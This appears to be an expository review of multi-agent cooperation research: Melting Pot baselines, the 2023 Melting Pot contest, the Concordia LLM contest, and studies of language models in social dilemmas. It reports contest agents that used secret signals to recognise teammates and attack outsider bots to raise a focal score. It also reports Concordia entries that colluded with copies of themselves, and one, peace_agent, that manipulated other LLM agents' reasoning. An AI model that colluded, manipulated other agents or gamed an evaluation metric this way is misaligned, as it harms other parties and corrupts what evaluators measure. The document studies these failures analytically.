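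Selfish training also gave little protection against aggressive co-players. In Territory: Rooms, selfish A3C agents earned 236 points each in training. A lone A3C agent among eight aggressive bots earned 27, while the exploiter baseline reached 273.

### The "lazy agent" explanation

Shared reward can also make a game harder to learn. Leibo and colleagues give two reasons, which they call credit assignment and spurious reward.

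Credit assignment means working out which actions earned the reward. If an agent eats one extra apple, its own reward rises by 1, but the average of N players rises by only 1/N. The average also changes whenever anyone else eats. Suppose each player's reward varies with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The average then has standard deviation σ/√N, and the ratio of the apple's effect to this noise is

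(1/N) / (σ/√N) = 1 / (σ√N).

For an agent that learns from its own reward, the ratio is 1/σ. With 16 players, the prosocial agent's ratio is a quarter of that, so it needs about 16 times as much experience to learn that eating apples is worthwhile.

Under shared reward, if an agent stands still while a co-player eats, its reward rises as much as the co-player's, and the learning algorithm may reinforce standing still. This spurious reward produces the lazy agents that Hughes and colleagues warned about.

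Shared reward can still be the better choice in a game like Clean Up, despite the noise, because most of the benefit of cleaning goes to other players.

Laziness and naive cooperation should produce different patterns of scores. Lazy agents should score badly even in training, while naive cooperators should score well in training but worse when a co-player takes advantage of them.

The Chemistry games fit the lazy-agent explanation. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around a map to keep food-producing reactions going. Selfish OPRE earned 238 points per player in training, while prosocial OPRE earned 5. A3C earned 82 when selfish and 49 when prosocial, and V-MPO earned 186 and 74. In Commons Harvest: Closed, selfish V-MPO earned 99 points in training and prosocial V-MPO earned 26. Strangers cannot have caused these losses, because the agents had not yet met any during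 training.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Commons Harvest: Open, the prosocial agents did much better than the selfish ones in training, so laziness does not explain the scores. In Commons Harvest: Open, prosocial OPRE's score fell from 64.0 to 23.7 when two greedy bots replaced focal players, and to 10.4 when six did. Selfish OPRE scored about 16 in every case. Its agents had always stripped the patches of apples themselves, and in training they did worse than players that moved at random, which scored 30.

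Some of the drop in the prosocial score was probably unavoidable, because greedy bots destroy patches of apples however carefully everyone else behaves. The rest reflects how the agents responded to the bots. The designers recommend firing at the bots whenever they come too close to a patch, but agents whose partners never overharvested in training had little reason to learn this.

### Agents that depend on one another's jobs

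The training average can be high even when some agents are lazy, if a few of their partners work hard enough. Universalization mode exposes this dependence by filling every place with copies of one agent.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is selfish OPRE in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles. The map has two cycles of reactions that make food, and both use up energy. Players can produce more energy only by bringing together by-products of the two cycles, so they must keep both cycles running. OPRE's score fell from 238 in training to 1.5 when all the players were copies of one agent, but it earned 139 to 178 in the four scenarios with strangers. The researchers conclude that some agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest. The other two selfish algorithms dropped similarly, A3C from 82 to 0.5 and V-MPO from 186 to 7, so this problem does not come from shared reward.

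Prosocial training did not prevent it either. The prosocial V-MPO agents ate 189 apples each in Clean Up, but 13.5 each when copies of one agent filled all seven places. This makes it hard to interpret their result of 28.4 apples each with three free riders. Three free riders may have been too many for a group that did clean, or the random draw may often have picked four agents with the wrong mix of jobs.

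Copies of one prosocial V-MPO agent did about as well as the full training group in the Prisoner's Dilemma (18.3 points versus 18.6) and Commons Harvest: Open (65.9 versus 65.7). The absence of specialists therefore cannot explain why prosocial V-MPO did so much worse with strangers in those two games.

### The 2022 baselines and the reversal

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with more than 50 substrates, more than 250 scenarios and three training runs for each algorithm on each substrate. Each agent again trained for a billion steps. In some two-player games they trained a pool of five agents instead of two, which gave each agent more varied partners.

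As before, prosocial agents did worse on average, and only they learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. But this time they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, and in Commons Harvest: Open and Commons Harvest: Partnership. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish version of every algorithm had beaten its prosocial counterpart in five of the six scenarios with strangers. Agapiou and colleagues do not explain the change, and the two studies differed in so many ways that any explanation is partly a guess.

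Changes to the algorithms could explain the difference in results. A3C (renamed ACB) and OPRE gained a reward-rescaling component, which might help prosocial agents in particular because averaging over eight players makes each reward smaller. But V-MPO already had this component in 2021, and its prosocial version still earned only 3.7 points among hare hunters, while the selfish version earned 20.8. The researchers also retuned the algorithms, partly to raise the group's total return in training. The retuning may have produced better cooperators, but they did not test its effect separately.

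Normalization is unlikely to be the main cause. It can change how much each scenario counts towards an average, but not which of two agents did better in a scenario. Selfish agents were ahead in five of six scenarios, so the weights would have had to shift a great deal for normalization to be the main cause.

The new rules for encounters are a more likely cause. From 2022, both players leave the map after an encounter, for 50 steps in the eight-player games and 5 in the two-player games, and both lose what they have collected. A defector no longer stays on the map with its items while its victim sits out a fifth of the game. The reward for defecting alone also rose from 4 points to 5, which worked against cooperators. If the old removal rule did lower the prosocial scores in 2021, dropping it may have more than outweighed the higher reward for defecting.

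The new scenarios probably contributed as well. In the 2021 Stag Hunt scenarios with strangers, focal players were always a minority. The 2022 version added two scenarios in which five focal players meet three bots, so much of the score depends on how well the five cooperate with each other. It also added two-player versions of both games. In these, the agent's only partner is a grim reciprocator, so an agent that defects cannot move on to six others.

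In Commons Harvest: Partnership, prosocial agents did well mostly when they were in the majority. In the 2021 results, the prosocial versions of OPRE and V-MPO outscored the selfish versions in all three scenarios where focal players were the majority, and scored lower in the other three. With two greedy bots among 16 players, prosocial V-MPO earned 49.5 points and selfish V-MPO earned 24.8. With four focal players and twelve reliable partners, prosocial V-MPO earned 4.6 and selfish V-MPO earned 35.1. Whether an average over scenarios favours prosocial agents therefore depends on how many of those scenarios have a focal majority.

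Rerunning the 2022 agents under the 2021 removal rule would show how much of the reversal the rule explains. Until then, the 2021 scores are weak evidence that prosocial training makes agents worse at the Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers. The failure among hare hunters is better evidence of naive cooperation, although the removal rule punished that failure too.

### One reward is not one network

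In both studies, the agents trained together but had separate networks. The prosocial agents shared a reward, so the results are better evidence about shared reward than about shared policies.

Universalization scores come closest to testing a shared policy, because one network controls every player. But that network was trained alongside others with different weights, and the test includes no unfamiliar players. A policy that had controlled all seven players in Clean Up throughout training could not have relied on another network to do the cleaning, so it might have learned to switch jobs according to what the other players were doing. The baselines don't show whether it would then have done better with free riders.

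*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a shared policy on three Melting Pot games, but for a different purpose. Its single network plays characters with different personas, and the experiment measures whether an observer could identify a character's persona from its behaviour. Random guessing among the ten personas would be right 10 per cent of the time. The method's top guess was right 69 per cent of the time in Clean Up, about 63 per cent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 56 per cent in Commons Harvest: Open. Without a training term that rewards consistency, accuracy was close to chance.

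Players that share a network can therefore behave differently from one another if the network gets a signal that tells them apart. The experiment did not measure how much these characters earn among held-out bots, so it provides no evidence on whether a shared policy cooperates well with strangers.

### Scores since 2022

Both sets of baselines are now old. Agapiou and colleagues described theirs as a reasonable rough estimate of how well off-the-shelf methods perform without careful tuning, and they encouraged other researchers to run their own. Later papers report higher scores on Melting Pot games, but many of these scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

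*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) compares several newer algorithms on Clean Up, a cooking game and the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, with five training runs each. On Clean Up, the widely used MAPPO scores 86.2 per cent, MAPPO with the paper's own addition scores 100, and the older COMA scores 0. These percentages appear to be relative to the methods compared, since the best method in every game has exactly 100 and the worst exactly 0. On such a scale, a score of 100 would not mean that the method has solved Clean Up. The scores are also the end points of learning curves, which do not by themselves show how agents would behave with co-players they had never met.

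*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) departs from the original test in a different way. It uses six games, including Clean Up, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents train on five of them and then play the sixth alongside teammates with fixed policies. This test is harder in one way, because the game is new to the agents. But a low score could come from the unfamiliar rules as easily as from the unfamiliar teammates. Melting Pot avoids this ambiguity by letting agents practise on the substrate first.

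Later scores that do come from held-out bots include those from the 2023 contest, which Tešić and colleagues reanalysed in 2025.

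## What happened when teams competed on the test

In 2023 Trivedi and colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation turned Melting Pot into a contest. More than 600 people took part. Teams could build agents by any method, and the three best shared $10,000. The organisers wanted agents that would cooperate while "remaining not too exploitable by antisocial others", but some of the highest-scoring entries cooperated only with their own side and attacked everyone else.

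### Four games and three rounds

| Substrate | Players | Public scenarios | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | 6 | Whether to cooperate or defect in each encounter |
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | Who cleans the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | Which colour of berry to plant, and who does the planting |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | Whether to stay in one's own room or invade others |

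Allelopathic Harvest has the least familiar rules. Its map holds 348 berry plants, which start out as equal numbers of red, green and blue. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other colour, and the other half have the same preference for green. According to Agapiou and colleagues, an unripe berry ripens at each step with probability

p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ · b,

where b is the number of berries of its colour on the map. If every berry is unripe, about 0.2 berries ripen per step with the equal mix, and about 0.6 if all 348 are one colour. A player who prefers red therefore gets half as much from each berry in an all-green field, but there are three times as many to eat. Everyone can gain from settling on one colour, but the two groups disagree about which, and planting takes time that a player could spend eating. Players can also fire at each other, and a second hit within 50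 steps costs the victim 10 points.

The contest had three rounds.

| Round | Scenarios | Teams | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 23 | 20 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 23 | 80 | 8 |

In the practice round, teams saw only their scores but had ten days to adjust their agents in response. For the final, each team chose up to three of its submissions and kept the best result. Tešić and colleagues note that eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes per scenario.

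### What a score above 1 meant

Trivedi and colleagues describe the scoring scale in two slightly different ways. In one passage, 0 and 1 are the worst and best baseline results in each scenario. In another, they are the results of the random agent and the exploiter. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told entrants in its *Evaluation Score Update* that the leaderboard had used the random agent and the exploiter by mistake. The organisers switched to the worst and best baselines for all later scores, including the final. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* rescales the scores again, but only to analyse the agents' abilities.

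The two scales agree in most scenarios. One exception is Clean Up SC 1, where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the raw scores that the old scale set as 0 and 1 were almost the same. AIcrowd expected the correction to shrink or stretch every team's score by the same factor. However, rescaling only some scenarios changes how much each counts in the average, so the correction could in principle have changed the ranking too.

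For the final ranking, AIcrowd averaged each team's scores within each game and then across the four games. Since a score can go above 1, a very good result in one game can make up for failure in another. Suppose one team scores 2.4, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and a second scores 1.1 in every game. The first wins by 1.15 to 1.10, although it falls far short of the best baselines in two games. The top two teams in the real contest also excelled in a few games and did very badly in others.

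Luck in individual episodes does not explain the ranking. The teams' 95 per cent confidence intervals barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarters of the episodes. Neither check shows whether the ranking would hold with different games and bots. Eight teams averaged above 1, but the 2022 baselines were only roughly tuned and not hard to beat.

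### How the leading entries worked

The appendix describes five entries from the top six teams.

| Team | Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Telling teammates from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (first place) | Hand-written rules | Collects defection items whenever it sees any | Agreed opening moves |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperates, but switches to defection after repeated defections | Line-up in Clean Up |
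| Tess-v1 | Independent learning with shaped rewards | Trained to cooperate | By the colour a player plants in Allelopathic Harvest |
| MeltingTeam | Independent learning with shared weights | Trained to cooperate | Wanted to, but found no way |
| rookie | Cooperative learning from summed rewards | Each agent cooperates or defects for life | Agreed opening moves and colours |

Marlshmallows wrote a separate program for each game. In Clean Up, its agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only harvest apples. One cleaner leaves when it has seen two other players in the water, and the other waits until it has seen three. Both also leave if they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, and return when the apples run out. Trivedi and colleagues think much of the team's success came from being able to watch its program play, find a weakness and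 correct the rule responsible. They expect trained agents to have the advantage in games with rules that are harder to understand.

Tess-v1 used shaped rewards, which means that the team rewarded its agents for useful steps as well as for the game's own points. In Clean Up, for example, agents who had recently cleaned got a reward whenever anyone ate an apple. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents got a reward for planting red and for removing players who planted other colours. Here the team ran into the problem with self-play described earlier. Once every agent planted red, there was nobody left to punish, and the agents unlearned firing at other players. The team restored the behaviour by adding players that moved at random, first eight and then twelve.

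MeltingTeam trained many of its agents with one set of weights, which the baseline studies had not done. In Clean Up, all the agents shared a policy, learned from the group's average reward and got a bonus for cleaning. The team's population, which included a shared policy, beat the baselines among strangers, but the altered rewards make it impossible to tell how much the sharing helped. The team also tried training with the bots from the public scenarios, which slowed training and didn't help much. Switching scenarios between episodes made training unstable because the rewards differed so much in size.

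The rookie team added up the agents' rewards and trained them with a value decomposition network. This method treats the value of a joint action as a sum of separate values,

Q(total) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N,

so that each agent can choose its own action by looking at its own term. The team added selfish players to its Clean Up training, because agents that had only ever met cooperative partners behaved badly without competitors. It also wrote some of the behaviour by hand, so the entry was only partly a learned one. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to turn blue to identify themselves, but a mix-up between the codes for red and blue spoiled the plan, and the team noticed only on the last day.

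### Recognising teammates and removing outsiders

Entries with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. In one of the organisers' videos of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents work together to remove the only bot, then divide the territory between themselves.

The winning program's agents recognise each other by their visible actions, the only form of communication the contest allowed. At the start of Territory, each agent turns and fires its paint beam in a fixed sequence, and the agents treat any neighbour that does not make the same moves as an outsider. Agents that meet later fire the paint beam once to identify themselves. Each agent has only eight other players to meet, so the agents also treat anyone who fires it more than eight times as an outsider. From step 70, they break through walls to take unclaimed land and land that belongs to outsiders. They hunt any outsider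 they can reach, staying out of its line of fire and striking during the delay after it fires.

The winning program attacks the bots in all four public Territory scenarios, even though the bots in two of them do nothing at all. In the other two the bots are aggressive, so removing them would be reasonable self-defence. The program's agents do respond differently to different players, which many baseline agents failed to do, but they respond to whether a player knows the signal. A robust conditional cooperator would respond to how the player behaves, and would leave a peaceful neighbour alone.

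In Clean Up, some focal agents used recognition less violently. They lined up to identify one another, started cleaning to trigger a bot that cleans when others do, and then left to eat apples while the bot worked. Trivedi and colleagues say that this is not necessarily antisocial. It keeps the river clean, but the focal agents are free riding on the bot's reciprocity.

The focal return rewards the attacks in Territory because it doesn't count the income that the bots lose. Suppose the walls produce W points in total, shared equally among nine players. If eight focal players remove the one bot and divide its land, each one's share rises from W/9 to W/8, a gain of 12.5 per cent. A lone focal player who could remove all eight bots would get nine times its original share. Both figures ignore the time that fighting takes and any walls it destroys.

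The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". To score this, they chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, then measured only the focal return. That score would measure cooperative intelligence if promoting welfare were the best way to get a high return. In Territory, an agent could get a high return by promoting welfare, but a higher one by taking the land.

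### Why hand-written entries did this more

Hand-written rules did particularly severe damage to the bots. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not planned for programmers exploiting it.

A programmer who knows the scoring rule can invent a secret signal for recognising teammates and add it to every agent in a few lines of code, but a learning agent would have to discover the signal and its use by trial and error. In self-play there are no outsiders, so recognising teammates brings no reward. Even when training includes outsiders, a signal is useless until other agents have learned to read it.

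The learning teams' accounts suggest that they would have done the same if they could. MeltingTeam considered the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be cooperating with focal agents and defecting against everyone else. It settled for unconditional cooperation because its agents could not tell the two groups apart using the images on their screens. The rookie team had the same aim and wrote recognition rules by hand. Learned agents may therefore have treated the bots better mainly because discrimination is hard to learn, and agents trained with stronger methods could treat them worse.

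Hand-written rules don't have to be hostile either. The monkey_king agents try to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defect only after repeated defections. In Territory, they begin by painting their own rooms and retaliate if someone paints over their walls. But they become more aggressive as the game goes on, and after 200 steps they invade the room above if most of its walls are unclaimed.

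### What the winner was bad at

Trivedi and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate ability profiles for eight submissions. They described each scenario by its game and by whether it put the focal players in the majority or the minority, required defence, or required flexibility. The winning submission was the weakest of the eight on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but generally very strong as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. Team 11's submission was the best at Allelopathic Harvest but poor at nearly everything else.

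The winner's program explains its weakness. Its agents have no recognition signal in the Prisoner's Dilemma and prefer defection items no matter who is nearby. In resident scenarios they mostly meet each other, so they would mostly get the low reward for mutual defection. Defecting brings a much higher reward to a visitor among cooperative bots, as it did for the selfish baseline agents in 2021.

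The profiles are rough estimates. The model had only 51 scenario scores for each submission, and a tenth of those, about five, were held back for testing. On the held-back scores, its mean squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for predicting the submission's average. A standard machine-learning model that gives no ability profile had a lower error than both, at 0.012.

Tešić and colleagues later used more of the data, with scores averaged over blocks of five episodes. They started from 16 labels for the kinds of cooperation a scenario demands and kept seven. Their model predicts a submission's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a product of seven factors:

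Λ = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇.

The factor λⱼ equals the submission's ability θⱼ if the scenario demands ability j, and a base rate ρ otherwise. Adding a demand for reciprocity therefore multiplies the predicted score by θ/ρ. For the winning submission this ratio is 0.416/0.837, or about 0.50, so its predicted score halves. For one submission from team 4 the ratio is 0.834/0.806, or about 1.03, so its predicted score hardly changes. When the focal players are visitors, the winner's predicted score instead rises by about 16 per cent and the other submission's falls by about 36 per cent.

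These numbers fit the winner's program, since almost nothing in its Prisoner's Dilemma rules depends on what a partner has done. But "reciprocity" here means scoring well in scenarios that people labelled as demanding it. The model does not account for which game each scenario uses, so if many of those scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, the low figure may partly reflect the winner's poor results in that one game. Some labels, including ostracism and time pressure, also had identical patterns across all 51 scenarios, so no analysis of these scores could separate them.

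### The organisers' three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hand-written policies overfit to the focal return more than learned ones. The videos and the bots' returns support this for the 2023 entries. However, banning hand-written rules would not necessarily solve the problem. Tešić and colleagues found that several learned submissions had base rates about as high as the winner's, and suspect that these submissions also gained much of their lead where cooperation made little difference. A team can also easily add a recognition rule to a trained network, as the rookie entry shows.

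They would also rank teams separately in each game, so that one or two outstanding results could not make up for poor results elsewhere. This is a good remedy, because a team that came first in two games and twentieth in two would have an average place of 10.5, behind a team that came fifth in all four. It would not discourage attacks on outsiders, because those attacks would still raise a team's rank in Territory.

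Their proposal to use several measures of social welfare comes closest to addressing the main problem, but the choice of measures matters. Total welfare would barely change under the attack in Territory, because it stays at W if the focal players take over the bot's walls without destroying any. The bots' average return would fall from W/9 to almost nothing, so measuring it would expose the attack at once. Because bots can also earn a lot by exploiting the focal players, a fairer rule might penalise a team only when peaceful or reciprocating bots earn less with its agents than with the baselines.

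### Whether the hidden scenarios tested generalization

The organisers kept the scenarios for the final secret, so the eight teams that scored above the best baseline could not study the bots in them. But the hidden scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones. For example, the organisers varied the number of focal players, or mixed reciprocating bots with bots that follow a convention. They later suspected that the two sets were more alike than they had expected, and that this helped teams win by excelling in only a few games.

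The practice round weakened the test further. The organisers had drawn its 12 scenarios from the final 51, so teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. At two submissions a day, a team could have tried about 20 versions of its agents and kept those that scored best. Because it saw only an average score, it could not have learned much about any single bot, but it could have found out which general approach suited the hidden set.

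The contest is therefore reasonable evidence that agents can cope with new combinations of familiar kinds of bot, but weak evidence about how they cope with new kinds. The same number of teams beat the best baseline in each of the three rounds. This would be expected if their agents generalised well, but also if the hidden scenarios were close variants of the public ones.

The winning Territory program makes the result even harder to interpret because its recognition rule does generalise. The rule works with any bot that isn't programmed with the signal, however that bot behaves, so it requires no understanding of strangers. Putting agents from different teams in the same game would have been a more demanding test, since some of the outsiders would have been looking for a signal of their own. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*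 (2025) describes the organisers' next contest, which switched to language-model agents and ranked them in novel scenarios.

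## Language-model agents among unfamiliar co-players

The trained agents in the Melting Pot contest started with no knowledge of anything outside their games, whereas a language-model agent starts with a great deal. It sends a description of its situation to a model trained on a huge collection of text, then acts on the reply. That text probably includes accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of Axelrod's tournaments, so the agent may already have the concept of a free rider when it first meets one.

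Agents that use language can also make promises and persuade each other. In Clean Up, an agent has to watch a stranger for a while to find out whether it will clean, but in a text-based version it could ask. A free rider can give the same answer as a cleaner, so the agent still has to compare what others say with what they do. It also has to keep its own promises, or it may lose a partner who would have reciprocated.

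It is much harder to guarantee that a language-model agent has never met its co-players in training. The developers of a Melting Pot agent know every player it trained with, but hardly anyone knows everything in a language model's training data. If a test co-player plays tit for tat, for example, that strategy may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

### The Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest took place in late 2024 and used Concordia, a text-based simulation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* compares Concordia to a tabletop role-playing game. A game master tells each player what its character sees, the player says in ordinary sentences what it wants to do, and the game master decides what happens.

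*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) describes the contest's five substrates.

| Substrate | What the players do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Whether to keep to what they agreed |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends, though some pubs close unexpectedly | Own favourite or the group's choice |
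| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | A better price or a surer deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Workers who stay at work keep earning while others strike |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | What each village contributes, and whether its people accept the deal |

The contest again used resident and visitor scenarios, which the organisers linked to three requirements. A good agent should resist the spread of non-cooperative strategies, keep its cooperation stable where possible, and change its habits only to adopt better ones. Resident scenarios test resistance and stability, while visitor scenarios test whether an agent can recognise and join a cooperative convention the majority already follows. The requirements barely cover the case of a lone cooperator surrounded by exploiters,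 as when prosocial Melting Pot agents kept hunting stag among hare hunters.

The contest also scored agents differently from Melting Pot. An agent's score depends on the proportion of players who play jointly cooperative strategies. The designers decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative, so they don't have to weigh one player's gains against another's. An agent gets no credit for exploiting a stranger, but it is less clear that it would lose anything by letting a stranger exploit it.

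The appendix instead describes scores based on individual returns, which a language model assigned after each game according to the outcome. The two methods should agree if cooperation is also the best way to earn a high return. The organisers designed most scenarios with that aim. The organisers of the Melting Pot contest had the same aim, but agents in Territory could still earn more by attacking the bots.

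Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. An agent's policy was

π = LLM(f(o)),

where o is what the agent has observed and f is code that prepares the text for the model. Teams wrote only f, which could store memories, do calculations or ask the model a series of questions before it acted. This stopped richer teams from winning with a better model. It also means that the contest compared ways of prompting one model and provides little evidence about stronger ones.

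### What the contest found

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents faced 14 held-out scenarios, some of which included uncooperative bots. On a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest, the average agent scored 0.426 overall, although the average approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

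Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the abilities they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower on substrates whose labels included persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers take this as a sign that the scenarios tested what they were meant to test.

The individual figures are harder to interpret because there were so few substrates. In the published list, only Reality Show has the convention-following label and only Pub Coordination has the coordination label. A low score in Reality Show might therefore reflect trouble with conventions or anything else that makes that substrate hard. The persuasion figure is easier to interpret, since every substrate except Haggling has that label. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the top agents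 from the rational agent.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. The uncooperative bots may also have lowered scores. Some participants complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest.

The scores do not show which kind of cooperation the agents had. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. This weakness could come from naive cooperation or from a small model losing track of the game, and teams often found that an agent said one thing and then did another. None of the results are evidence of robust conditional cooperation.

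### When the entries met each other

In the final, the best entries played with one another, so each faced unfamiliar agents that other teams had built for their own purposes. The report counts five finalists in some places and six in others, probably because the final tables list five entries plus the rational agent.

The rankings changed considerably between the evaluation phase and the final. The entry MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its co-players, came first in the evaluation phase with an Elo rating of 1588. In the final it came last on Elo with 1433, behind the rational agent's 1459, and placed fourth under three voting methods. The entry taehun_cgcal, which looked for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit, rose from fourth on Elo in the evaluation phase to first under every method in the final.

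These results suggest that skill with designers' bots may not carry over to other people's agents. But the differences between agents were modest. In the evaluation phase, the top entry was rated 176 Elo points above the bottom one, which implies that it would beat the bottom entry about 73 per cent of the time.

Some teams again built agents that tried to recognise their own side. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found fellow colluders. They ranked 20th and 23rd out of 26 entries, including the baseline. Recognition had helped to win the Melting Pot contest, but it may have been less useful in Concordia, or Gemma 2 may have been too weak to do it.

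Another entry, peace_agent, exploited the fact that its co-players were language models. It tried to manipulate their reasoning by repeating their stated plans back to them with small changes. In Concordia, a co-player's words can become part of the text an agent uses to decide what to do, whereas a bot in Clean Up can mislead an agent only through its actions.

### Language models in Axelrod's game

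In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in each of five phases, and between phases the more successful strategies gained copies at the expense of the rest. The prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise total score and a list of the moves so far.

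The chance that a match would end after any round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. This matters because cooperation pays only if there are enough future rounds in which to enjoy it. If δ is the chance of another round, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner is at least as good as steady defection when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least one half. It is 0.9 or 0.75 in the longer matches, so cooperation is right there, but only 0.25 in the shortest ones.

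Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, 77 per cent when the chance was 25 per cent, and 2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the shortest matches, with rates of 88, 87 and 96 per cent at the same three chances. In those shortest matches, GPT-4o mini soon died out, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16.

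GPT-4o mini was a naive cooperator in the shortest matches, consistent with Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of OpenAI's models as trusting, but it usually retaliated in the long ones. In those matches, it cooperated only 15.5 per cent of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and 8.9 per cent of the time after mutual defection. This behaviour resembled grim trigger with occasional forgiveness. Its overall rate of cooperation was high largely because its partners gave it little reason to retaliate.

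The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed all the classic strategies except a random player and one that infers its opponent's strategy. The first four rows of the table show how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. The last two rows are calculated from those probabilities, assuming that a model responds the same way to every partner and remembers only one round.

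| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both cooperated | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| After only the partner defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| After only the model defected | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| After both defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Long-run cooperation with a partner that always defects | 51% | 24% | 14% |
| Average rounds to restore cooperation after tit for tat defects once by mistake | 2.7 | 7.9 | 77 |

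None of the three models does well on both calculated measures, which are how quickly a model recovers from a mistake and how well it limits its losses to a defector. Claude 3 Haiku recovers quickly but would keep cooperating with a defector in about half its rounds, which makes it the closest of the three to naive cooperation. Gemini limits its losses, but its reciprocity is brittle because it would take 77 rounds on average to restore cooperation after a mistake, and the matches lasted at most 30. GPT-4o mini falls between the two.

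The calculation may be unfair to all three. A model might forgive one partner and punish another, and the averages would not show this. The tournaments also included no unconditional cooperator or unconditional defector, which are the simplest tests of whether a model exploits others or cooperates naively. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four main tournaments only once, and all the models in the study are small and now old.

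### Newer models among partners who give nothing or everything

The most informative evidence from 2026 comes from a public goods game with unfamiliar scripted co-players, reported in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, each player loses everything with probability p.

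A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. When everyone else contributes exactly their fair share, a player who does the same is certain to keep 20 units. A player who contributes nothing expects to keep (1 − p) · 40 units, so contributing the fair share is better only when p is above one half.

When copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed almost twice as much. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect.

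Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five partners who followed a fixed rule. If the partners never contribute, the model can't reach the target with its own 40 units. Partners who each contribute 4 units every round reach it without the model after six rounds. In both cases, the model's contributions are wasted. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed before and after the outcome was settled.

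| Model | Before, partners give nothing | Before, partners always give 4 | After, partners give nothing | After, partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Some early contributions to partners who give nothing are reasonable, because the model has no information that they follow a script. But two or three rounds in which all five partners give nothing are a clear warning. If a player contributes 2 units each round, the target stays reachable until the end of round six, by which time the player has given 12 units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 13.6 units, so it kept contributing until the target became unreachable and then stopped. Its contributions depended more on the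 state of the pool than on its partners' behavior.

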